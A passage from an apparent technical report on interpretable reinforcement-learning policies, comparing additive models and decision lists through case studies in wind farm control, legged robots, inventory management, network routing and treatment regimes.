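Neural additive models are attractive for policies mainly because they are differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change to any parameter would change the output. Standard policy-gradient methods depend on this, so a neural additive policy can learn directly from reward. An EBM doesn't work with these methods and usually has to learn by copying an expert. After training, a designer can record each network's output across the range of its feature, then discard the networks and keep only the curves.

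*NA2Q* (Liu, Zhu and Chen, 2023) applies the additive form to teams of agents. It models the team's value as a sum of curves, one for each agent's own action value, plus terms for pairs of agents. A reader can see how much each agent contributes to the team, but the agents still use neural networks to compute their own values from what they observe.

### Reading a curve as part of a policy

When the action is continuous, the output of a shape function has the same units as the action. Software usually shifts each function so it averages zero over the data, and combines the shifts into one constant. In the heating example, the constant is 3 kW. The weather function is +1 when it is cold and −1 when it is mild, and the room function is +2 below target and −2 otherwise. On a cold day with a warm room, the policy therefore heats at 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 kW. A reader can explain this decision by listing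 its three parts, or plot the two functions to see how the policy behaves everywhere.

Additive policies with discrete actions are harder to interpret because, as with the weights of a linear policy, only the differences between the actions' curves matter. Suppose that in Mountain Car the velocity curves are 10v for pushing left, 20v for not pushing and 30v for pushing right. The curve for "left" rises with velocity, but the car becomes less likely to push left because the other two curves rise faster. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) identifies this as the basic difficulty with such models and proposes two requirements. A curve should rise where the average probability of its class rises, and it should have no unnecessary jumps. Subtracting 20v from all three curves gives −10v, 0 and 10v. This leaves the policy unchanged, and the curve for each push now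 rises or falls with the probability of that push.

This correction doesn't reduce the number of curves. An additive version of the Mountain Car policy with 50 levels of force would have 100 curves, and one for Seaquest would have 3,240. The four control studies below use continuous actions, which need only one set of curves for each action component.

### A wind farm that helps to balance the grid

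*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, by Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, reports the most detailed test of an additive policy. A wind farm sells its expected output a day ahead. Every 15 minutes, the Belgian grid operator settles the difference between what the farm sold and what it produced, at a price that depends on whether the grid had too little or too much power. If there is a surplus and the price is negative, the farm earns money by producing less than it sold. But the final price is known only after the 15 minutes are over, and the 370-megawatt farm in the study is large enough to move it.

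The expert was a neural policy trained with soft actor-critic. Each minute it chose how far to deviate from the farm's schedule, based on five features: the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's accumulated surplus or shortfall in the current period, the error in its own power forecast, and the minute of the period. Bruninx and colleagues distilled this policy into EBMs and into decision trees of depth 2 and 3. They also included a price threshold controller, a common choice in industry. It runs the farm at full available power when the price is above €230 per megawatt-hour, at minimum power when it is below −€186, and on schedule in between.

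The policies were trained on 18 months of data and tested on the next six months, in a simulator that recalculates the price when the farm changes its output. Costs in the table are in euros per megawatt of capacity per 15-minute period. R² is calculated against the expert's actions.

| Controller | R² | Mean cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 | – |
| Price threshold | – | 1.47 | 54% |
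| Tree, depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 62% |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% |
| EBM, all terms | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% |
| EBM, selected terms | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% |
| EBM, selected terms, weighted by value | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% |
| Neural expert | – | 0.21 | 93% |

The full EBM's cost was less than half the better tree's and close to the expert's, although it reproduced only 61 per cent of the variation in the expert's actions. LightGBM, an ensemble of trees with no additive restriction, reproduced only 72 per cent. Some of the remaining variation may be impossible to copy, because soft actor-critic trains a policy that samples its actions from a distribution.

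The comparison with trees is uneven, since a tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests and eight possible actions, while the full EBM has five curves and ten heat maps. Bruninx and colleagues didn't report results for larger trees, which might have narrowed the gap. Their result tables also contain no linear policy, so they don't show how much the EBM's curves and heat maps improved on a plain weighted sum.

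### The price of removing terms

The full model had a heat map for each of the ten pairs that five features can form. Bruninx and colleagues considered it too hard to interpret. They also wanted every effect to be justifiable, meaning that a market specialist could explain it to the grid operator and the wind farm's owner.

One curve failed this test. It raised the farm's output when the farm had already produced more than it sold in the current period, and lowered it when the farm had produced less. This makes sense while the farm is deliberately holding back power, because it continues that strategy. But a bad wind forecast can also cause a surplus or shortfall, and the curve would then widen it, whatever the grid needed. Bruninx and colleagues replaced the curve with a heat map that combines the accumulated position with the forecast error. Their final model has one curve, for the price,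 and six heat maps.

This selection lowered fidelity (R²) by only 0.04 but raised the cost from 0.36 to 0.63. For a farm of this size, the difference is about €100 every 15 minutes, or €3.5 million over a year at the same rate (calculated for this report).

It is also debatable how much easier the smaller model is to read. An effect that the designers removed as a curve can return inside a heat map. The accumulated position still appears in two of the six. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, a neural model with pairwise terms, propose three rules to keep such terms under control:

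- Sparsity: rank the terms by how much variation they explain, then keep the smallest number that predicts almost as well as the best set on validation data.
- Heredity: allow a heat map only if at least one of its two features also has a curve of its own.
- Marginal clarity: during training, penalise any overlap between a heat map and the curves of its features.

The second rule would remove three of the six heat maps in the wind farm model, because price is not one of their two features. The rule assumes that features with no effect of their own rarely matter in combination. Yang and colleagues cite evidence for this from published experiments, but a pure exclusive-or violates the assumption.

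*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) avoids heat maps differently. It gives each feature several small predictors instead of one, and a gate sets each predictor's weight based on the context. This lets a feature's effect depend on the other features, but readers can no longer rely on a single curve to see that effect.

### Weighting by return

Bruninx and colleagues recovered some of the lost money by changing the loss. Ordinary distillation minimises the average squared difference between the expert's action a and the copy's action â. They multiplied each difference by a weight that depends on the return g that followed:

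loss = average of ω(g) × (a − â)²

The weight gives decisions that paid off more influence on the fit. Raw returns would be misleading, because in some periods every controller loses money. If the farm sold more power than the wind can deliver and the price is positive, it can do little but produce as much as possible. Bruninx and colleagues therefore based the weight on the expert's profit minus that of the price threshold controller. They capped extreme values, rescaled the differences to between −1 and 1, and applied an exponential function so that every state kept some weight.

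VIPER weights a state by how much return the worst action would lose there. The weight here depends on how much the expert gained over a simple rule. This puts less weight on imitating the expert where it did worse than the rule, which is sensible if the copy will replace the expert. But a good result may also come from luck. And since the farm receives one payment per period, all 15 minutes of a profitable period get the same weight, including those in which the decision made no difference.

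The weighting lowered the cost from 0.63 to 0.58 and left R² unchanged at 0.57. The saving is about €650,000 a year at the same rate (calculated here), but it offsets less than a fifth of the cost added by removing terms. Bruninx and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so a difference this small may not be reliable.

### A jump in the price curve

The additive policy's price curve is mostly as expected, with less output at negative prices and more at positive ones. But the policy still holds back power when the price is slightly positive. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that this may be because the price could soon fall. During a surplus, the price can stay above zero because some power plants pay to reduce their output, which saves them fuel. Once the operator has used up these offers, the price turns negative.

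The second surprise is a sharp drop in output at prices between −€150 and −€200, where the policy reacts more strongly than at even lower prices. Bruninx and colleagues found in the data that the final price was more likely to stay negative when the estimate fell in this range. They suggest that other companies may use threshold controllers that respond only to lower prices. Below the threshold, these controllers would all react at once and could together turn the surplus into a shortage.

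Without this check, a reader could easily have dismissed the drop as an artefact, because boosted trees produce stepped curves, and some steps reflect only the position of a bin edge or a few unusual examples. A spline might have smoothed the drop away. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, cite evidence that spline-based models miss real jumps that tree-based models capture.

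In distillation, unlike in ordinary data analysis, the designer can check whether a jump is real simply by querying the expert policy on either side of it. In this case the neural policy showed the same drop. If a jump is an artefact, the designer can edit the lookup table directly. Nori and colleagues describe such repairs, for example forcing a curve to rise throughout.

Jumps can also make the action switch back and forth between two values when a sensor reading hovers around a bin edge. This may be a bigger problem when controlling a motor than when managing a trading account. Averaging several EBMs trained on different samples makes the jumps smaller, and neural additive models can avoid them altogether.

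*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that a GAM made of step functions can, in theory, be rewritten as a decision tree with one level per feature and one branch per bin at each node. With five features and 32 bins each, the full tree could have 33.6 million leaves (calculated for this report), although merging branches that lead to the same action would shrink it. The GAM's five curves contain the same information in 160 numbers, one for each bin of each feature.

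### Walking robots

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, used EBMs to control a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, a task where mistakes have faster consequences. They first trained neural experts to make the robot walk, trot, pace and bound, using 205 hours of simulated experience for each expert. They then distilled each expert into three separate policies. One was an EBM, another was a set of ordinary boosted trees, which can combine any number of features, and the third was a symbolic policy, a formula that a genetic algorithm assembles from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine.

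Training the copy took only ten minutes of simulated movement per gait, but standard DAgger produced unstable gaits. In the modified version, the expert and the copy take turns within an episode. At first the expert chooses every action, then every second one, and by the end only every eighth. The robot therefore shifts gradually from the states the expert visits towards those the copy visits, instead of falling over at once and filling the data with states that no good policy would visit.

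| R² on the expert's actions | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| Boosted trees | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Symbolic formula | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.656 |

When the copies controlled the robot alone, the EBMs earned about 3 per cent more reward than the expert at trotting, 2 per cent more at pacing and nearly 7 per cent more at bounding. The robot stayed upright for the whole test with the EBMs, but managed no more than a couple of strides with the symbolic policies. Acero and Li think a longer search might have found better formulas, so the poor result may be due to the genetic algorithm rather than to formulas in general.

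The wind farm EBMs all had a lower R² than the symbolic policies, but still cut costs by at least 80 per cent. They could do so because the wind farm starts afresh every 15 minutes and a poor decision costs some money, whereas a robot that missteps may fall. The fidelity a policy needs depends on how easily the controlled system recovers, as the bounds for DAgger would suggest.

The EBMs matched the boosted trees without combining more than two features at a time, so interactions between three or more features seem to matter little for copying these gaits. But a high R² may be easier to reach here than it appears, because the state includes the robot's previous action, which was often the most important feature in the boosted trees. The policy sets new joint targets 50 times a second, so the targets may change little between steps, and a copy could score well by mostly repeating the last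 action. A linear policy could do this too, but Acero and Li didn't test one.

They print one heat map from the trotting policy, for the front left hip. It combines the previous action and the position of a joint on the opposite hind leg. The contribution is positive when the previous action is positive and the position negative, negative when the signs are the other way round, and close to zero otherwise. Acero and Li compare this to a signed exclusive-or. As they describe it, however, the pattern doesn't need an interaction at all if the positive and negative contributions are about equal in size. Two curves can reproduce it (worked here):

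½ × sign of previous action − ½ × sign of joint position

This gives +1 and −1 in the two cases where the signs differ and 0 in the two where they agree. The previous action is the position the joint was told to reach, so the term seems to measure roughly whether the joint is lagging behind its target, as it might when the leg is carrying weight. The heat map hides this physical meaning, which is the kind of confusion Yang and colleagues' third rule is meant to prevent.

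### An additive policy trained on reward

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management* (Siems, Schambach and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural additive policy directly with proximal policy optimisation, without an expert. The policy runs a three-stage supply chain in which each stage orders goods from the one before it. The 33 state features are the three current stock levels and the orders each stage placed over the last ten steps. The policy chooses three new order quantities, and its reward is the revenue from customers minus the costs of stock and orders.

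Training also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a state is. Siems and colleagues used an ordinary network for the critic because it plays no part in choosing actions after training. They trained 20 additive policies and 20 ordinary networks, and ran each 50 times for 60 steps. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, the additive policies earned 793 and the networks 730. The upper end of the networks' 95 per cent confidence interval was 750, below the additive policies' lower end of 780.

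A large enough network can represent anything an additive policy can, so the networks must have been harder to train or too small. Siems and colleagues searched only networks with up to 32 units per layer. Further tests in their appendix were less favourable to the additive policies. One set added a sudden surge in demand that began halfway through the episode and then faded. A surge of strength 1 doubles average demand at its start.

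| Training | Test | Additive | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | Normal demand | 793 | 730 |
| Normal demand | Surge of strength 1 | 727 | 630 |
| Normal demand | Surge of strength 4 | −27 | −126 |
| With surges | Normal demand | 321 | 606 |
| With surges | Surge of strength 1 | 117 | 452 |

Training with surges made both kinds of policy worse, and the additive ones much worse, even though it should have prepared them for surges. These results come from only five training runs per policy class, and Siems and colleagues call them surprising. In another test, policies from normal training ran for up to 420 steps, and only the networks stayed profitable. Siems and colleagues speculate that a stable policy needs interactions between features. The pattern resembles that of linear policies on simulated robots, which did best when every episode stayed close to familiar states.

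### Curves that trade off against each other

The policy has 99 curves, one for each feature and order quantity. Siems and colleagues show three for the stage closest to the customer. A large order in the previous step increases the next order, up to a point where the curve flattens. They suggest that a large recent order may signal unfilled demand. A large order that the second stage placed seven steps ago reduces the next order, which they interpret as a guard against overstocking. Shading on the plots shows how often the policy encountered each value. Most orders were below 15 units, so the curves are based on much less data above that level.

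These explanations are plausible, but the features are closely related. Today's stock results from past orders and sales, and orders in neighbouring steps probably depend on each other. Statisticians call it concurvity when a curve of one feature nearly equals a sum of curves of the others. Adding a multiple of that curve to the first feature's curve and subtracting the same multiple of the matching curves from the rest then barely changes the model's output, so many different sets of curves can describe almost the same behaviour.

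Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which one feature is almost exactly the square of another. They trained two neural additive models, one on each feature. The typical errors were 0.528 and 0.539, a difference about the same as the spread between training runs (about 0.01), yet the models attribute the output to different features.

In the heating example, suppose that cold weather and a cold room always occurred together in the recorded states. The expert would then raise the power by 6 kW whenever both were present, and the data could not be used to determine how much of the increase was due to each. Backfitting would assign all 6 kW to the feature it fits first. An EBM with a learning rate of 0.01 would assign 50.25 per cent to the first feature and 49.75 per cent to the second (calculated for this report). Neither result matches the true split of 2 kW and 4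 kW.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that one clearly determined model may be enough for automating decisions, because the main requirement is then predictable behaviour. For a policy, that holds only while the features stay correlated. For example, a heating policy that gives all the weight to the weather and none to room temperature heats a warm room on a cold day and leaves a cold room unheated on a mild one. A surge in demand or an unusually long episode can break such correlations, so the choice among seemingly equivalent curves may affect the return as well as the explanation. Siems and colleagues didn't test whether this contributed to their results.

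*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes training neural additive models with a penalty on correlation between the outputs of different curves. A stronger penalty makes the curves less entangled but worsens the fit, so the designer has to choose a balance. Zhang and colleagues object that if two features are identical, the penalty makes the model drop one of them arbitrarily. They also found, when they applied the penalty to two strongly correlated features, that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other in a nonlinear way. They recommend giving specialists several models that fit about equally well, instead of just one.

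Someone who distils a policy can also present the expert with states in which the linked features don't follow their usual relationship, such as a cold room on a mild day, and add its responses to the data. This works only if the expert has learned sensible behaviour in those states. A neural policy that has never met them may respond arbitrarily, and the curves would then reflect those arbitrary responses.

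### One layer of splines for network traffic

Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, also trained a readable policy directly on reward. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network puts a learned curve on each connection, where an ordinary network has a weight, and each unit adds up the curves that lead into it. With several layers, the later curves act on sums of earlier ones, which mixes the features. Singh and colleagues used a single layer, so the policy is

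action = clamp(ψ₁(x₁) + … + ψₙ(xₙ))

where each ψ is a spline plus a fixed basic function, and "clamp" cuts the result off at −1 and 1. Between these limits, this is exactly a GAM. The name refers to a theorem that sums of curves, applied twice in succession, can represent any continuous function, but a single layer doesn't have that power.

The policy divides a company's traffic between a 6-megabit-per-second private link and a 15-megabit-per-second internet connection. An action of 1 puts all the traffic on the private link, −1 puts it all on the internet, and 0 splits it in proportion to their capacities. The state has ten features, including demand, delay and losses on each link. Singh and colleagues trained policies for two rewards, one for delivering the requested speed and one for avoiding lost data. Both rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

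| Policy | Reward for speed | Reward for low loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −6.28 | −13.13 |
| One-layer additive policy | −6.27 | −13.28 |
| Formula extracted from its curves | −6.31 | −13.56 |

Over 100 episodes, the standard deviations were about 1.7 for the first reward and 3.3 for the second, so these differences are all too small to distinguish the policies.

To obtain the formulas in the last row, Singh and colleagues approximated each curve with a simple function and dropped those that contributed little. For low loss, they arrived at

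a ≈ 1.9 − 1.1(⅔Δ + 1)² − 0.4λ + 3.33d + 0.1u

where Δ is the recent change in total demand, and λ, d and u are the demand, delay and utilisation of the internet link. When all four are zero, a is 0.8, and the private link gets about 78 per cent of the traffic flows. Suppose instead that demand jumps by 0.3 of total capacity, while λ is 0.5, the delay 0.05 seconds and u 0.8. The formula gives 0.36, which lowers the private link's share to 46 per cent (both shares worked here). A network operator can check each step of this.

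The formula for speed contains a term with an unexpected sign, which sends more traffic to the internet link when that link loses more data. Singh and colleagues point out that losses stay below about 0.15, which limits the term's effect to 0.14. Delay and loss on the same link both rise with congestion, so this could be another case of two related features offsetting each other, with the delay term having the main effect and the loss term correcting it.

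The low-loss formula is also almost linear. Multiplying out the square gives

a ≈ 0.8 − 1.47Δ − 0.49Δ² − 0.4λ + 3.33d + 0.1u

and in the example above the squared term changes the action by only 0.04. A linear policy with the same cut-off at −1 and 1 would probably have done about as well. Singh and colleagues didn't train one, and neither did the three other studies, so it remains open how much return any of these policies owes to its curves.

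## How are decision-list policies learned, and what have they achieved?

Boosting and gradient descent can fit an additive policy because a small change to a curve changes the output only a little, whereas the output of a decision list changes in jumps. Moving a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 flips the action in any state that lies between the two values and otherwise has no effect. Rivest's procedure avoids this problem by adding one rule at a time, but it works only if some list fits every example exactly. A list never fits noisy patient records exactly, and it rarely fits a neural expert's decisions exactly. Later methods therefore look for lists with a high return and accept some disagreement with the examples.

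### Treatment plans written as lists

Doctors often choose a drug, see how the patient responds, and then continue or switch. Statisticians call a policy for such a sequence of decisions a treatment regime. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, learn a regime with one decision list per stage. The state is everything the doctor knows about the patient so far, including earlier treatments, and the return is the sum of the outcomes. Each rule compares at most two features with thresholds. The method learns from records of a trial that assigned treatments at random, or from observational records that meet some further assumptions, and needs neither a neural expert nor a simulator.

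It works backwards through the stages:

1. For the last stage, estimate the Q-value of each treatment for each patient with a flexible regression.
2. Build a list that earns a high average Q-value.
3. Go back one stage. Credit each patient with the outcome of that stage plus the Q-value they can expect if the list from step 2 chooses the next treatment.
4. Estimate Q-values from these totals, build a list for this stage, and continue until the first stage has one.

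In step 3, Zhang and colleagues calculate values on the assumption that a simple list will choose the remaining treatments, so a treatment that works well only with a complicated follow-up is not valued for that benefit. VIPER and EXPLAIN instead use the expert's values, which can lead a surrogate towards a path that only the expert can complete.

For the regression they use kernel ridge regression, which predicts a patient's outcome mainly from the outcomes of similar patients. They then choose the rules one by one. Each candidate rule, "if the patient is in group R, give treatment a", gets the score

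average estimated outcome + ζ × share of patients in R + η × (2 − number of features tested)

The average is calculated as if patients in R received treatment a and everyone not yet covered received the treatment with the highest Q-value. The designer tunes the sizes of the two bonuses, ζ and η, which favour rules that cover many patients and test few features. Replacing the flexible policy with a rule usually lowers the average somewhat, a loss that Zhang and colleagues call "the price paid for interpretability".

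One of their examples shows why this calculation should assume that the remaining patients get their best treatment. A single feature x is spread evenly between −2 and 2. Treatment A has an outcome of x(x − 1) and treatment B has the negative of that, so A is better below 0 and above 1. An earlier version of the method judged a first rule by giving everyone else one fixed treatment. Under that assumption, no single threshold beats giving A to everybody, which gives an average outcome of 1.33, so the search stops. The newer version accepts "if x ≤ 0, A" as its first rule, because that rule loses nothing if the remaining patients get their best treatment, and then splits those patients at 1. The finished list gives an average outcome of 1.42, the highest any policy can reach (both averages were calculated for this report).

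Testing every pair of thresholds directly would take time proportional to the cube of the number of patients. Zhang and colleagues instead first sort the patients by each feature. When a threshold moves past one patient, only that patient's contribution to the average changes, so the program can update the score instead of recomputing it. With a search tree for pairs of features, the time grows slightly faster than the number of patients.

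### What the consistency theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the number of patients grows, their method converges to the list that the same rule-by-rule search would build from the true Q-values. That list need not be the best one, so the theorem is weaker than their description of the method as "consistent for the global maximizer", which would mean that it finds the best list given enough patients.

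In an invented example, 100 patients are ranked by severity. The 40 mildest each do 1 point better on drug A than on drug B, the next 30 do 10 points better on B, and the 30 most severe do 10 points better on A. The list may have only two rules, counting the default, and the bonus for coverage is small. The search first gives A to the 40 mildest because they are the largest group it can treat without loss. The default must then give one drug to the other 60, which loses 300 points in total. Giving A to the 30 most severe and B to everyone else would lose only 40. A third rule would remove the loss, so the problem is worst for very short lists, which are also the easiest to read.

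The theorem bounds the share of patients whom the learned list treats differently from the list it converges to as the number of patients grows. Each additional rule makes this bound shrink more slowly. In a one-stage problem with four features and twice-differentiable Q-functions, halving the bound takes about 23 times as many patients for a list of two rules and 108 times as many for a list of three (worked here). Actual lists may converge faster than the bound implies. If every feature takes only a few distinct values, the share falls exponentially with the number of patients.

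### Lists against linear policies in simulated trials

Zhang and colleagues compared their decision lists with three kinds of policy in five simulated trials. The first estimates a linear Q-function for each treatment and picks the treatment with the highest value. The second searches directly for a good linear policy and comes in two versions. The third estimates Q-values with random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. The table gives mean outcomes with 400 patients, averaged over 1,000 data sets, and shows only the better version of the direct search.

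| Simulated trial | Lists | Linear, from Q-values | Linear, direct | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, ring-shaped effect | 6.94 | 6.66 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| Two stages, linear effects | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.37 | 3.71 |
| Three stages, thresholds | 18.60 | 8.41 | 16.22 | 18.02 |
| The same with 47 added noise features | 18.84 | 8.61 | 10.75 | 17.04 |
| Ten stages, seven treatments | 26.80 | 16.65 | – | 24.73 |

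The decision lists performed best in every row but one, where they trailed by 0.02. With only 100 patients, they still performed best in the last three rows, but in the ring-shaped trial they scored 6.63, slightly worse than giving everyone the same treatment in the second stage.

The third and fourth trials suit lists unusually well. At each stage the best treatment depends on whether a single measurement exceeds a threshold, so a list with one condition and a default is optimal and would score 20. A linear policy can represent the same threshold exactly, so the 8.41 in the table reflects poor fitting rather than a limit of the policy class. The linear Q-functions fitted poorly because the outcomes are not linear in the features, even though the best treatment rule is. The direct search also produced linear policies and scored almost twice as much. It lost most of this lead when noise features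 were added, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a penalty that can't exclude irrelevant features.

They suggest that lists beat random forests because simple policies generalise better from few patients. That is plausible, but the lists were also learned using a different regression, which may also explain the result. The comparison leaves out the policy that follows the kernel regression's Q-values directly, so it doesn't show how much return was lost by restricting the policy to a readable list.

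### A regime for bipolar depression

The clinical example uses a trial in which patients with bipolar disorder took mood stabilisers and, in addition, one of two antidepressants (bupropion or paroxetine) or a placebo. After six weeks, patients who had responded continued as before. Those who had not responded to an antidepressant could take a higher dose, and those who had not responded to the placebo received one of the two antidepressants at random. The outcome was a depression score at week 12, where lower is better. For the first stage the method produced this list:

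if depression score > 8.625, bupropion; else if depression score ≤ 4.875 and the patient is not white, paroxetine; else placebo.

For the second stage it produced:

if mood elevation score ≤ 0.875, bupropion; else if depression score > 8.5, bupropion; else paroxetine.

Earlier analysis of the trial had found little benefit from adding antidepressants for everyone, so a regime that reserves them for some patients is medically interesting. Zhang and colleagues offer the lists as hypotheses for further research and don't claim to have shown that patients would do better under them.

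The lists are at least easy to challenge. A clinician can see that the first one depends on race and ask whether this has a medical reason or comes from a handful of patients. A regime made of kernel regressions could depend on race just as strongly without anybody noticing.

### What the tests cost

A decision list can choose an action without using every feature, whereas a linear or additive policy needs all the features in its formula. In the second list above, a patient with a low mood elevation score gets bupropion whatever the depression score, so the doctor doesn't need to measure depression to choose the treatment. Zhang and colleagues point out that this matters when a feature is an expensive biomarker.

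Suppose a patient should get a drug if either a €10 questionnaire or a €200 blood test is positive (invented numbers). A policy that joins the two tests with "or" in a single rule requires both results and costs €210 per patient. If the policy is split into two rules with the questionnaire first, only patients whose questionnaire is negative need the blood test. If 40 per cent are negative, the average cost is €90. With the blood test first and a positive rate of 30 per cent, the average is €207. All three versions give each patient the same treatment, so a learning algorithm that scores policies only on medical outcomes will score them equally and may not select the cheapest.

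*Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes* (Lakkaraju and Rudin, 2017) presents another decision-list method, which includes cost in its objective. In general, a designer can account for the cost of tests by subtracting it from the return. In the example, the blood test adds €80 to the average cost per patient, so a learner would drop it unless the patients it identifies gain more than that on average. The η bonus of Zhang and colleagues is cruder because it counts the features in a rule but ignores their cost.

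### Rules about kinds of objects

The rules in the medical lists refer to a fixed set of measurements. Planning problems have no such set, because one problem may involve five parcels or blocks and the next fifty. Fern and colleagues therefore learn policies in a language that describes objects and the relations between them.

Suppose a robot arm has to uncover block A in a pile. A relational list could be:

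if the arm holds a block, put it on the table; else if some block above A has nothing on top of it, pick that block up; else stop.

The list works for any number of blocks because it refers to a kind of block rather than a particular one. A linear policy over ordinary features would need a feature for every ordered pair of blocks to show which block is on which. Ten blocks would require 90 features and twenty would require 380 (calculated here), and the weights learned with ten blocks would include none for the features involving an eleventh. Fern and colleagues note that learned value functions for such problems also failed to generalise well when the number of objects changed.

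A decision-list policy can be learned by improving it in rounds. In each state it visits, the program tries every available action in a simulator, then follows the current policy for a fixed number of steps, and averages the returns over several runs. The action with the highest average becomes the training label for that state. A learner then fits a new policy to these labels. It can build the list much as Rivest did, each time adding a rule that assigns good actions to many of the remaining states. The next round starts from this new policy.

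Labelling states takes a lot of computation. With 20 actions, ten runs per action and 50 steps per run, each state requires 10,000 simulated steps (this report's calculation). The method also requires a simulator that can start from any state. However, it needs no expert, because the simulations show how to improve on whatever policy the designer has.

The first round is difficult because a random policy almost never reaches the goal of a hard planning problem, so all its returns are equally bad. Fern and colleagues therefore start with easy problems. The program picks a starting state, takes a short random walk of a few actions, and makes some properties of the resulting state the goal. A random policy sometimes solves such a problem. Once the learned policy solves these problems, the program lengthens the walks to make harder ones.

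The policies also often did well on problems from planning competitions, and in the deterministic domains they compared favourably with FF, a leading planner of the time. At the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, the system came second of three in a track for planners tailored to each domain. It had learned its policies, while its competitors used policies written by people. Fern and colleagues found limitations in their experiments and did not claim that the method finds optimal policies.

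### Soft rules trained by gradient

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, make the list itself trainable from reward. They replace each yes-or-no condition with a degree between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−α(β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ − φ)))

The weights β combine the features, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the degree rises from 0 to 1 around it. A soft list then mixes its rules:

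output = p × action probabilities of this rule + (1 − p) × output of the rest of the list

A small change in any weight now changes the action probabilities slightly, so standard policy-gradient methods apply. Silva and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation.

They also considered training by Q-learning but advised against it, based on a small example. An agent moves along four states in a row and earns rewards in the middle two. It should move right in states 1 and 2 and left in states 3 and 4, so the correct threshold is 2.5. With everything else set to suitable values, they calculated the thresholds at which training would stop changing the threshold. Q-learning had five, only one of them correct. Policy gradient had one, at about 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting state. The example shows how Q-learning can get stuck with this kind of policy, though one example with four states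 can't prove a general rule.

A soft list is not readable, because every rule applies to some degree in every state and each condition weighs all the features. Silva and colleagues therefore harden the list after training. In each condition, they keep only the feature with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. They also keep only the most probable action for each rule.

Hardening can discard much of a policy, as the linear CartPole rule that SILVER extracted shows. The rule's largest weights are 1.09 on the angle and 1 on the angular velocity, and its constant is 0.018. Hardening would reduce it to "push right if the angle is above −0.017" (our calculation), which ignores how fast the pole is falling. The result also depends on the units. If the angle were in degrees, its weight would drop to 0.019 and the hardened condition would test angular velocity instead, although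 the original policy would be unchanged.

Silva and colleagues measured the loss on four tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, tracking two wildfires with drones, and a small battle in the game StarCraft II. The table gives average returns.

| Policy | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Hard list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
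| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Hard tree | 499.5 | −88.0 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree fitted to recorded actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

The soft policies match or beat the network on every task, within the variation between runs. The hard policies, the only ones a person could read, beat it only at wildfire tracking. Hardening took 163 points off the list's return on Lunar Lander and nearly all of its score in StarCraft II, where the soft list had done best. A soft list can rely on weighted sums and partial matches throughout training, and it isn't trained to work without them. Hardening removes both at the end, so these losses don't show that no good hard list exists for the two tasks.

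Silva and colleagues fitted a tree to the actions of the best model for each task. The hard policies outperformed this tree, by a factor of seven on Cart Pole, but it was a weak baseline because it was trained by behavioral cloning rather than with DAgger or VIPER.

On the wildfire task, the hard tree did not use the actions "south" and "east" and tested only the distances to the north and west, because the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest. A firefighter who reads the tree can tell that the policy would be useless in a different wind. Silva and colleagues also had 15 people work with a tree, a list and a simplified network, an experiment that belongs with the other evidence on how people read policies.

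### When a rule depends on all the rules before it

The main objection to decision lists is that a reader can interpret only the first rule on its own. Each later rule applies only to states that match none of the earlier rules.

The default in the first bipolar list, "else placebo", illustrates this. This single recommendation covers two different groups: all patients with depression scores above 4.875 and up to 8.625, and white patients with scores of 4.875 or less. To find the second group, the reader has to negate the previous rule. This quickly becomes impractical in longer lists. If 19 rules with two conditions each come before the last one, a patient can fail each of them in two ways, which gives up to 524,288 combinations (calculated for this report), though many may be impossible or overlap.

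Unordered rules avoid this problem. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022) learn a policy that uses a set of boxes to choose between two treatments. Each box sets a range for each feature, such as age between 20 and 60 and weight below 80 kilograms. The policy gives one treatment to every patient inside at least one box and the other to everyone else. To explain why a patient gets the first treatment, a doctor needs to show only one box that contains the patient.

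The explanation is less simple for a patient who doesn't get the treatment, because the doctor has to show that the patient lies outside every box. With three or more treatments, boxes for different treatments could also overlap, and the designer would have to decide which box takes priority, which would bring back the order that the boxes were meant to remove.

Their order also makes lists shorter, because a general rule doesn't have to exclude the exceptions listed before it. In a set of boxes, the general rule has to leave out each exception, so it may take several boxes to express.

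### Searching for boxes

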